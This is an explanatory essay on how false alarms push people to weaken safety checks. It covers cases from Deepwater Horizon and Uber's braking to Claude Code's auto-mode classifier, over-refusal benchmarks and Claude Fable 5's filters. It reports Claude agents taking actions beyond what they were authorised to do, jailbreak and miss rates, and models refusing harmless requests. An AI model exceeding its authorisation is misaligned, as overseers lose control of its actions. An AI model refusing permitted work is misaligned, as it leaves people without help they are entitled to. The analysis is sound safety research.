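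The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Three months later Mike Williams, its chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that managers had "inhibited" the general alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at three in the morning, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

The system still monitored the rig for fire, explosive gas and toxic gas and fed its readings to a computer. But its sirens and lights no longer came on automatically, according to WBUR's *Worker* (2010). PBS reported that the alarm had been in this state for a year. When Williams told supervisors, they replied that they had orders to keep it that way, according to an account republished by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. This weakened the check by hiding its output, one of the ways described earlier, because a person now had to notice the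 reading and decide to sound the alarm.

Fox News reported that the alarm did not trigger in the emergency and workers had to use the loudspeakers. Williams believed that a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. Transocean, the rig's owner, responded with statements from crew members who had heard alarms and with part of an April inspection report on the gas detectors. But the crew could have heard an alarm that someone sounded by hand, so their statements don't show that the automatic alarm worked.

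Automatic alarms can also do damage. A contributor to a maritime forum, in the thread *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'*, said that inhibiting alarms and shutdown systems was common practice on rigs. The contributor gave the example of a button that cuts all power, which would be valuable in a gas leak but would leave the rig without propulsion if someone pressed it in heavy seas. One forum post is weak evidence of what rigs usually do, but the worry is reasonable. Uber had a similar worry about its self-driving test car braking needlessly.

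The rig had also won praise for going years without a lost-time injury, meaning one serious enough to keep a worker off the job. Nobody has shown a link between that record and the inhibited alarm. Silencing false alarms at night would not have improved the record directly, since a false alarm is not an injury. Williams was told that the alarm was inhibited so that people could sleep.

### Customers who rejected a better bug finder

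Coverity, a software company, sells a tool that searches code for bugs without running it. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010), the tool's developers describe customers who resisted improvements to it because of a number.

At one company, version 2.4 of the tool found about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed about 1,200 of them, leaving about 1,200. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, which found 3,600. The manager was furious because the number of errors on a graph had tripled, even though the programmers' fixes were still in place and the code was better than before.

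Bessey and colleagues attribute such reactions to the bonuses managers get when a measure of something bad goes down. Customers kept the error count from rising in several ways. Some never upgraded the tool, which guaranteed an improvement. Others refused to upgrade before a release or a meeting, or upgraded and then went back to the old version. Some upgraded only the checkers whose errors they usually fixed. Refusing to upgrade before a release was most common at companies that used the tool to decide whether their software was ready, where a missed bug mattered most. The count stayed low because the companies checked less thoroughly, as with the hospitals that scanned fewer patients for blood clots.

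Coverity adapted its product to these customers. It tried to keep changes in the set of reported errors below 5% per release, which ruled out many kinds of analysis. For years it dropped its checkers for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time. The tool could find these errors fairly easily, but many users couldn't understand the explanations, and users tended to label any report they didn't understand as false.

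When Coverity had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false positives, it usually chose fewer false positives. Once more than about 30% of reports were false, people began to ignore the tool and missed real bugs among the false reports. A less sensitive tool that programmers trust may catch more bugs in practice than a sensitive one they ignore.

Some customers stayed on the old version so that a graph wouldn't look worse. This is good evidence that a target can make people refuse a better check, because the developers describe the customers' motive as well as their choice. But these counts were internal, the stories are a vendor's recollections of unnamed customers, and nobody measured how many bugs were missed.

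### Google's 10% limit

Google has an explicit rule for when to disable a check. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes Tricorder, a system that runs automated checks on each change a programmer proposes and shows the warnings during review. People can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on a warning. If more than 10% of the clicks for a check are "Not useful", the Tricorder team disables the check until its authors improve it. The paper's first author chose 10% "somewhat arbitrarily", though it later seemed to suit developers and matched the limit at other companies.

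The limit is a share of warnings, so a check needs a precision of about 90% as developers judge it. Sonar, which sells a similar tool, advertises a "false positive rate" of 3.2%, based on users' feedback on 137 million issues in 2025. This rate is also a share of flagged issues, so it is equivalent to a precision of 96.8%.

Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer does nothing about it, even if the warning is correct. One check flagged code that passed the wrong kind of placeholder to a function. About once a week a developer complained that the check was wrong, but it was right every time. The team rewrote the message to show which placeholder the function accepted, and the complaints stopped. If the team had looked only at the number of complaints, it might have removed an accurate check.

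A uniform limit also applies equally to minor and serious bugs. Google partly makes up for this with about 70 optional checks, some of them too noisy for general use, which projects can turn on if they suit their code. In January 2018, about 2,500 projects used at least one.

The Tricorder team has rarely removed a check permanently for exceeding the limit. On several occasions it disabled one while the check's author revised the noisy parts. At that time, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, compared with 250 "Not useful" clicks, so the system overall was well within the limit. Check authors know how to get a disabled check turned back on, which gives them a reason to repair it, whereas the manager in Coverity's story had no similar reason to accept the upgrade.

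### Permission prompts for coding agents

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software. By default, it used to ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

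An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. To test whether people noticed danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people at their own computers may be more careful. Still, the decline during a session is what alert fatigue would produce.

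Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, an AI model that judges whether to allow an action. A fast first stage leans toward blocking. A second stage reasons more carefully about the flagged actions and can allow them.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

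The second stage works like a higher threshold. It removes about 95% of the false positives but more than doubles the misses. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, it would prevent nearly 800 wrongful blocks for each extra dangerous action it let through. That may well be a good tradeoff, because users would probably go back to bypassing every check if the classifier blocked one harmless action in 12.

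Anthropic could have advertised only the flattering 0.4%, but it also published the 17% miss rate and called it "the honest number". The 17% is based on 52 actions by Claude that went beyond what Anthropic employees had authorised, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

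In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though users can still choose manual approval. Its main evidence was that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, also attacked the classifier with artificial examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The announcement doesn't give a new false positive rate, so readers can't tell whether the classifier now blocks more harmless actions.

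Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users mostly chose their own mode, and may have used the two for different work.

Alert fatigue can explain the new default, even if advertised safety figures played no part. Anthropic also had a commercial reason, because agents that don't stop for permission can work for hours. Among its business customers, users of auto mode completed about 25% more code changes.

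An outside test gave much worse results than Anthropic's. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios based on four routine tasks, such as deleting old branches of code and restarting services, with instructions that were often deliberately vague. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%, and blocked 20% of the harmless ones. More than a third of all actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode automatically allows some kinds, including edits to files within a project. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach it.

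The vague instructions probably explain much of the gap. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, and a vague request makes that mistake easier. The outside test also used an older Claude model, and another AI model did much of the labelling. Neither the outside test's 81% nor Apollo's 7% is a miss rate for ordinary use, because both tests used situations designed to make the classifier fail.

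## Why did Uber's test car hold back its emergency brakes?

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to delay emergency braking because they worried about false alarms, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to brake instead. Four months before the crash, the company had also set a target for smoother rides.

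### One "bad experience" per ride

Uber called it a "bad experience" when a car braked too hard, jerked forcefully or did something else that might startle passengers. In one week of March 2017, its cars averaged 2 miles between bad experiences on one Arizona route and 7 miles on another, according to an internal report described in Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*.

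In November 2017, a member of Uber's product team sent a document that allowed only one bad experience per ride in a big demonstration planned for the end of the year. Business Insider reported this after viewing internal documents and interviewing seven current and former employees. Uber's self-driving unit was well behind its competitors, and its leaders feared that the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it. They also planned to take Khosrowshahi for a ride the following April.

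Engineers told Business Insider that they could easily make the ride smoother, but with software this immature, doing so meant letting the car ignore some of what it detected, whether or not it was real. The team that ran check C in the worked example had the same choice between repairing it slowly and removing it quickly.

Two days after the document went out, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply in an emergency. They wrote that such manoeuvres carried "real-world risk" if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't paying attention. A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

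Uber's crash record suggests that the engineers had reason to worry. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed needless braking. Employees told Business Insider that the shadows of tree branches sometimes made the car stop, but Uber denied this.

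### A one-second delay

The NTSB describes how the car handled emergencies at the time of the crash. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of what the car could manage on a good surface. It also did so if the braking force had to build up faster than a set limit, 5 metres per second cubed. It then followed these steps:

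1. It held back braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The NTSB calls this "action suppression". The operator got no alert.
2. If the hazard was still there, and braking within both limits could prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

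Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be reasonable in a system under development, but concluded that holding back hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads more dangerous.

### The last six seconds

The car's own records show what the software did as it approached Herzberg.

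| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected Herzberg; the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as an unknown object that wasn't moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Reclassified her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
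| 1.2 | 43 mph | Predicted a collision with a "bicycle"; action suppression began |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Action suppression ended; the alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators regularly encountered people who did.

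The one-second delay probably didn't determine whether the car hit the pedestrian. The car's late recognition of her did more harm, and the limits that kept its braking gentle also contributed. When the delay began, the car was roughly 70 feet away, and at the software's braking limit it needed almost 90 feet to stop. Without the delay, it would still have hit her at between 32 and 36 mph, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up left too little time to slow down. If braking could have built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 24 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. These speeds are rough calculations from the car's records and ignore any lag in the brakes.

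### Volvo's brakes and the operator

The test car was a modified Volvo XC90, which came with its own system for warning drivers and braking automatically. Uber had set this system to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. An early article, *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (Los Angeles Times, 2018), cited federal investigators as saying that Uber did this to prevent erratic slowing. The NTSB's final report instead gives two technical reasons. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize one system over the other if both sent commands.

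Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 variations that changed Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British laboratory, Thatcham Research, reconstructed the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

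Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argued in *Uber declares itself devoted to safety* (2018) that developers have a sensible reason to disable a carmaker's emergency braking system. It may brake for a false alarm, and the main software can't release the brakes. He suggested feeding the carmaker's signal into the main software, which would brake unless it had a reason not to. But he thought the real failure was Uber's management of its operators, because every prototype sometimes needs a person to step in.

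The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against complacency. When automation rarely fails, people stop watching it closely, an effect similar to alert fatigue.

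Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, with a simpler tablet to help, so that it could run more cars. This change came within weeks of the email that made the remaining operator responsible for emergency braking. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the video.

### What Uber changed afterwards

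Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. By the time it resumed in December 2018, it had removed the delay, and the car would brake hard even if braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Volvo's system stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radar to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system had priority. The software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

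In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. This shows that Uber could do without the delay at low speeds once it had improved the software, but not that the engineers could have safely removed it in 2017, when the cars drove at up to 45 mph.

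### Did the comfort target cause the change?

This case fails the first question of the five-part test described earlier because Uber didn't publish its count of bad experiences. However, the planned demonstration was meant to impress the public as well as the chief executive.

The target came first by two days, which is close enough to suggest a link, and an employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also produce a smoother ride. But the engineers may have been discussing the change for weeks before the document went out. The only reason given in the email is safety, and Business Insider quotes no message in which anyone proposed turning off hard braking to meet the target. Uber also partly restored swerving, which fits a safety motive slightly better than a comfort one, since a sharp swerve would startle passengers too.

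It is also uncertain whether the email refers to exactly the same change as the action suppression the NTSB described. The engineers wrote of suppressing "plans with emergency actions", which sounds like the same thing, but the NTSB doesn't date the feature or mention the comfort target.

Some employees blamed the ride planned for Khosrowshahi, while others blamed poor communication, which left teams unaware of what other teams had disabled. Bonuses for reaching milestones may have added to the pressure. At most, the documents support the conclusion that Uber wanted fewer sudden manoeuvres, both for comfort and because it feared false alarms, and that turning off hard braking helped with both.

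### California's count of human takeovers

Journalists also used a public statistic to rank self-driving car companies. For years, California required companies that tested on its roads to report their disengagements, the occasions when a car stopped driving itself, often because the human operator took over. Fortune (2017) compared Uber's leaked results with the 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles reported by Waymo, Google's sister company, and the 18.5 reported by Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. Uber's operators in Arizona were taking over about once a mile.

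These figures weren't fully comparable. Fortune noted that Uber drove many of its miles in the middle of Pittsburgh, which is harder than driving on a California highway. Anand found that Waymo's 124 reported disengagements left out many thousands that the company considered routine.

A human operator is a check on the software, and an unnecessary takeover is a false positive. But a disengagement rate counts necessary takeovers too, so it rises even when the operator prevents a crash. Suppose an operator takes over 50 times in 1,000 miles, and five of those takeovers prevent a crash. If the operator waits longer to be sure a takeover is needed, the total might fall to 20, but one of the five might come too late to prevent a crash. The company could still report a 60% improvement in its disengagement rate.

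According to Business Insider, Uber conceded in its safety report after the Tempe crash that some of its ways of measuring progress had created "perverse incentives". Business Insider explained that a focus on miles driven without human help can make employees feel pressure not to take control. Uber promised to find other measures. It also said that it had ended milestone bonuses and that only a few people had received them. The Eno Center for Transportation noted in *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for "Tractable, Credible" Safety Metrics* (2018) that Uber's report called for better metrics but didn't fully develop any.

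There is no evidence that this incentive contributed to Herzberg's death. Arizona didn't require disengagement reports, and the operator was looking at her phone rather than hesitating to take over.

California abolished disengagement reports in new rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports had included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave little insight into safety. The industry had made the same argument. Companies now have to file monthly reports on:

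- takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the software from driving reliably
- driverless cars that become immobilised
- miles driven in testing
- hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

Precautionary takeovers by operators no longer make a company's figures worse. But this gives companies a new reason to classify takeovers as precautionary, although the DMV can ask for more information about any failure they report. San Francisco's county transportation authority had told the DMV that it needed rates per mile as well as counts (SFCTA, 2025), and the mileage reports partly meet that request.

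The braking reports could encourage companies to limit emergency braking, as Uber did. A company must report any braking above 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). Uber's limit in Tempe was 7 metres per second squared, so braking within that limit could still have triggered a report. The easiest way to reduce the number of reports would be to make the car brake less sharply. The DMV knew that hard braking can be the right response, and it narrowed the rule so that harmless manoeuvres wouldn't mislead the public. Companies must also report what the car braked for, how far away it was and how fast the car was approaching it, which should help the DMV distinguish real hazards from false alarms. But if a car fails to brake when it should, there is no braking event to report.

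## Does a lower refusal rate mean a less safe AI model?

An AI developer has a choice much like that of Uber's engineers. It can lower over-refusal by training the model to recognise harmless requests, or by making it refuse fewer requests of every kind. The second method also raises harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model helps with (its miss rate). A lower refusal rate therefore does not show whether a model has become less safe.

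### How do researchers measure over-refusal?

Models rarely refuse ordinary requests, so researchers test for unnecessary refusals with harmless requests that look dangerous. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such questions by hand, including where to buy a can of coke and how to kill a Python process (a running program). They added 200 harmful questions with similar wording, such as how to kill a person, because a model that answers everything would score perfectly on the harmless ones. They read each answer and labelled it as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

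They tested two of the models with no system prompt and with one that contained safety instructions. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's request.

| Model | Harmless questions fully refused | Harmful questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta), with safety instructions | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 2, without them | 14% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI), with safety instructions | 9.6% | 3.5% |
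| Mistral 7B, without them | 0.8% | 64% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 6.4% | 0.5% |

The measured refusal rate depends on who or what labels the answers. For Llama 2 with its instructions, human labellers counted 38% of answers as full refusals and another 22% as partial ones. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" classed 48% as refusals, while GPT-4 labelled 30% as full refusals and 6% as partial ones. The phrase search counted a helpful answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with an apology.

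*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used AI models to write its questions. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and turned each into five harmless ones. Three other models voted on whether the new versions were harmless, which left 80,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues then picked out about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused, and added 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

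Refusal rates in such tests are much higher than people see in everyday use. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, refused 91% of the hard prompts, partly because the researchers had chosen prompts that leading models refuse. Meta put Llama 2's false refusals at about 0.05% on a set of ordinary requests, according to a passage quoted in *llama we doing this again*. Both 0.05% and 38% can be correct for Llama 2 because the rate depends on the prompts, so a developer can advertise a very low rate by choosing easy ones.

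Whether a model refuses a request can also depend on how it is worded. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a test of more than 10,000 prompts that included different wordings of the same requests. Models often accepted one wording and refused another. Llama 2 13B refused 62% of the prompts, and GPT-4o mini refused under 4%.

### Meta removes Llama 2's safety instructions

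Anonto and colleagues write that false refusals "push developers to loosen safety constraints", but they don't test this. Llama 2 is an example of such loosening. After Röttger and colleagues published an early version of their results and others made similar criticisms, Meta stopped including the safety instructions by default. Its stated aim was to reduce false refusals.

The change seems to have had little effect on safety. Full refusals of harmless questions fell from 38% to 14%, and Llama 2 still didn't fully answer any of the 200 harmful ones, although partial refusals of those rose from one to five. But zero in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. The harmful questions were also single, plain sentences that weren't designed to trick the model, and Röttger and colleagues warn that they are not a full safety test. The instructions may have helped more against people who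 were trying harder to get harmful answers.

Meta thus switched off a safeguard because of its false positives, after outside critics had published a figure for them. But Meta's own published rate was already close to zero, and user complaints might have led to the same decision without any figure.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Cui and colleagues compared 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. Successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo fit this pattern. Their refusal rate on the hard harmless prompts fell from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. GPT-4 was an exception, since it refused about as few harmless prompts as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo but was much safer.

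*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and reported almost no relation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful ones. Most of the models were small. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek R1 7B refused even fewer harmless prompts, 0.3%, but gave harmful answers to 30% of the harmful ones. The Indian model Airavata did badly on both measures, refusing 41% of the harmless prompts and giving harmful answers to 12% of the harmful ones.

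A month earlier, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and a harmless rewrite of each. On average, the models broke medical ethics rules on 54% of the harmful instructions and refused 12% of the harmless ones. The two rates were unrelated across all 72 models, but strongly related within both the Claude and Google Gemini families.

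Cui and colleagues correlated over-refusal with refusal of harmful requests, so their result needs its sign reversed to be comparable with the others. In this table, a negative number means that models that over-refused more tended to comply less with harmful requests.

| Study | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 32 | −0.89 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 | −0.03 |
| Nakao and Takemoto, all models | 72 | −0.10 |
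| Nakao and Takemoto, Claude only | 7 | −0.89 |
| Nakao and Takemoto, Gemini only | 7 | −0.82 |

The −0.03 probably understates the relation, because one outlier, Airavata, obscures much of it. Without Airavata, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.38. Correlating the models' ranks, as Cui and colleagues did, gives about −0.32 with Airavata included. With so few models, either result could still be due to chance. Al Hasan and Biswas also had trouble measuring harm. Their two AI judges agreed almost perfectly on which models refused most (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on which did most harm (0.36), and random measurement errors weaken any correlation.

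The studies also define safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted refusals, so a model that refuses many prompts of every kind scores as both safe and over-cautious. Al Hasan and Biswas counted an answer as harmful only if its content was harmful, so a model can answer a hostile question by correcting it and still score as safe.

The within-family results also need some caution, because each family has only seven models and Nakao and Takemoto decided to look at the families separately after noticing the pattern.

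Even so, there can be a trade-off within families and no relation overall. Models differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and in how cautious their developers have made them. Suppose two models, A and B, each have a strict and a loose setting, and B is better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

| Model and setting | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
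| A, strict | 20% | 10% |
| A, loose | 10% | 20% |
| B, strict | 10% | 2% |
| B, loose | 2% | 10% |

Loosening either model reduces over-refusal but increases harmful compliance. Across all four rows, however, the correlation between the two error rates is almost exactly zero. A company that replaced strict A with loose B could cut over-refusal from 20% to 2% without any more harmful compliance. If it loosened A instead, over-refusal would fall by half and harmful compliance would double.

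How much the models differ in caution may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. In the OR-Bench study, models refused from 3% to nearly 100% of the hard harmless prompts, so differences in caution could easily outweigh differences in skill. In the robot study, 44 of the 72 models refused under 10% of the harmless instructions, but those 44 models' violation rates ranged from 6% to 98%.

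Better training can produce a model like B. Safety training usually includes example answers that open with a stock apology and then explain what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) deleted the apology and kept the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B then fully or partly refused 29% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 61%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. On tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into dropping its safeguards, compliance averaged about 20% with or without the apology. Most of the drop in refusals therefore seems to come from better judgement, and a little may come from leniency.

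### What do added defences cost?

Developers can also add a defence to a finished model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared 11 such defences on six open-weight models. The results for a later version of Mistral 7B show how much the drawbacks vary.

| Defence | Harmful questions accepted | Harmless XSTest questions fully refused | Ordinary requests fully refused |
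|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard: a second model checks the answer | 25.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Perplexity filter: blocks oddly worded text | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Intention Analysis: the model first works out what the user wants | 14% | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| PriorityGoal: tells the model to put safety first | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Self-Defend: the model examines the request before answering | 1% | 80.8% | 67.7% |

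Self-Defend stopped nearly all harmful answers but made the model almost useless. Mistral's score on school maths problems also fell from 55% to 1%. The perplexity filter blocked over 40% of ordinary requests and stopped hardly any harm, so a developer who switched it off would lose very little protection. PriorityGoal offered a much better trade-off between safety and usefulness, at least on Mistral. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, it raised acceptance of harmful questions from 7.5% to 26%, so a developer can't assume that a defence that suits one model will suit another.

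The effects of simple safety instructions vary in the same way. When Cui and colleagues told models to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large refused about 20% more of the harmful prompts and 10% more of the harmless ones. In the robot study, a reminder to act responsibly raised over-refusal in one small medical model from 7% to 96%.

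Where a developer puts a filter also affects both violations and refusals. In Meta's internal tests of Llama Guard 4, described on a model page hosted by NVIDIA, checking users' requests reduced violations more than checking the model's answers did, but it also raised refusals more.

### Do developers report both kinds of error?

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025) introduced a new family of models. Meta advertised that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). The claim, as Axios quotes it, includes no refusal rate for harmful requests. The website ConductAtlas reproduces a passage from Llama 4's model card, the document describing the model, about Meta's attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It lists the risks Meta focused on, including chemical and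 biological weapons, child safety and cyberattacks, but gives no results.

Most questions about politics are harmless, and a model can answer more of them while still refusing to help with a weapon, so the advertised drop in refusals isn't evidence that Meta weakened a safeguard against such dangers. The critics Axios quoted were worried instead that Meta was steering Llama to the right to please the Trump administration.

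The refusal rate also doesn't show which settings a product uses. Meta tells developers to run Llama with separate filters, according to Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. These filters can block harmful requests that the model would answer, but they can also block harmless ones, so a finished product may answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones at quite different rates from the model alone.

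In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor on some safety tests. This doesn't necessarily mean that Google had made the model refuse less. In the robot study, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46% of the harmless instructions, nearly four times the average and far more than later Gemini models. The two tests used different prompts and settings, and perhaps different versions of the model, so their results don't contradict each other. To tell whether Google had traded safety for fewer refusals, one would need both error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and its predecessor from the same tests.

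Developers also report over-refusal in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. These figures usually compare a model with its predecessor, which can mislead readers who want to know how it compares with its rivals. Anthropic claimed in its report on Claude 3 that needless refusals had fallen, but Cui and colleagues found that the Claude 3 models refused more harmless prompts than most others. Both claims are right, because Claude 2.1 had refused 99.8% of the hard prompts and Claude 3 Opus refused 91%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then refused only 44%. Newer Claude models didn't always refuse less, though. In the robot study, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 34% of the harmless instructions, more than most other Claude models.

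A system card that gives both error rates is useful only if both were measured on the same version of the model, with the same instructions and filters. If a developer measures harmful compliance with its filters on and over-refusal with them off, the two figures together will look better than those of any system people can use.

Even a matched pair of rates applies only to the software in which the developer tested the model. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026), Lee, Sriram and Erichson gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, three times each, without trying to trick it. On its own, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 2% of the requests. When the researchers put it in each of five programs that let it work as a scientific agent, the rate stayed at 2% in one and rose to 72% in another.

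## How were the filters on Claude Fable 5 loosened and tightened?

A published error rate can also go out of date, because a developer can change a model's filters without changing the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and changed its filters three times in the next two months. Users complained that the filters blocked too much, while the US government worried about what they let through.

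### How a request reaches an older model

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer filters and which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, such as companies that defend critical software. Anyone can use Fable 5, so Anthropic surrounded it with classifiers that each watch for a particular kind of misuse. Anthropic described them in its launch announcement, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds some detail. They work as follows:

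1. The classifiers look for signs of hacking, of research in biology or chemistry that could help someone make a weapon, or of an attempt to copy Fable's abilities into a rival model.
2. If no classifier reacts, Fable 5 answers.
3. If one does, Fable 5 gives no answer. In Anthropic's own apps an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user.
4. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get an error message by default, though they can choose fallback.

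Falling back to an older model usually inconveniences a user less than a refusal, which is a good reason to tolerate more false positives. It can also make a company's refusal rate look better, because the rate falls even though the filter flags exactly the same requests.

Anthropic had used such filters before, on a narrower range of requests about weapons. It called them Constitutional Classifiers because it trained them on examples generated from a written "constitution" of what to allow and block. In early 2025 it reported that a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks but blocked too many harmless requests. A revised version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 it described a newer version that refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

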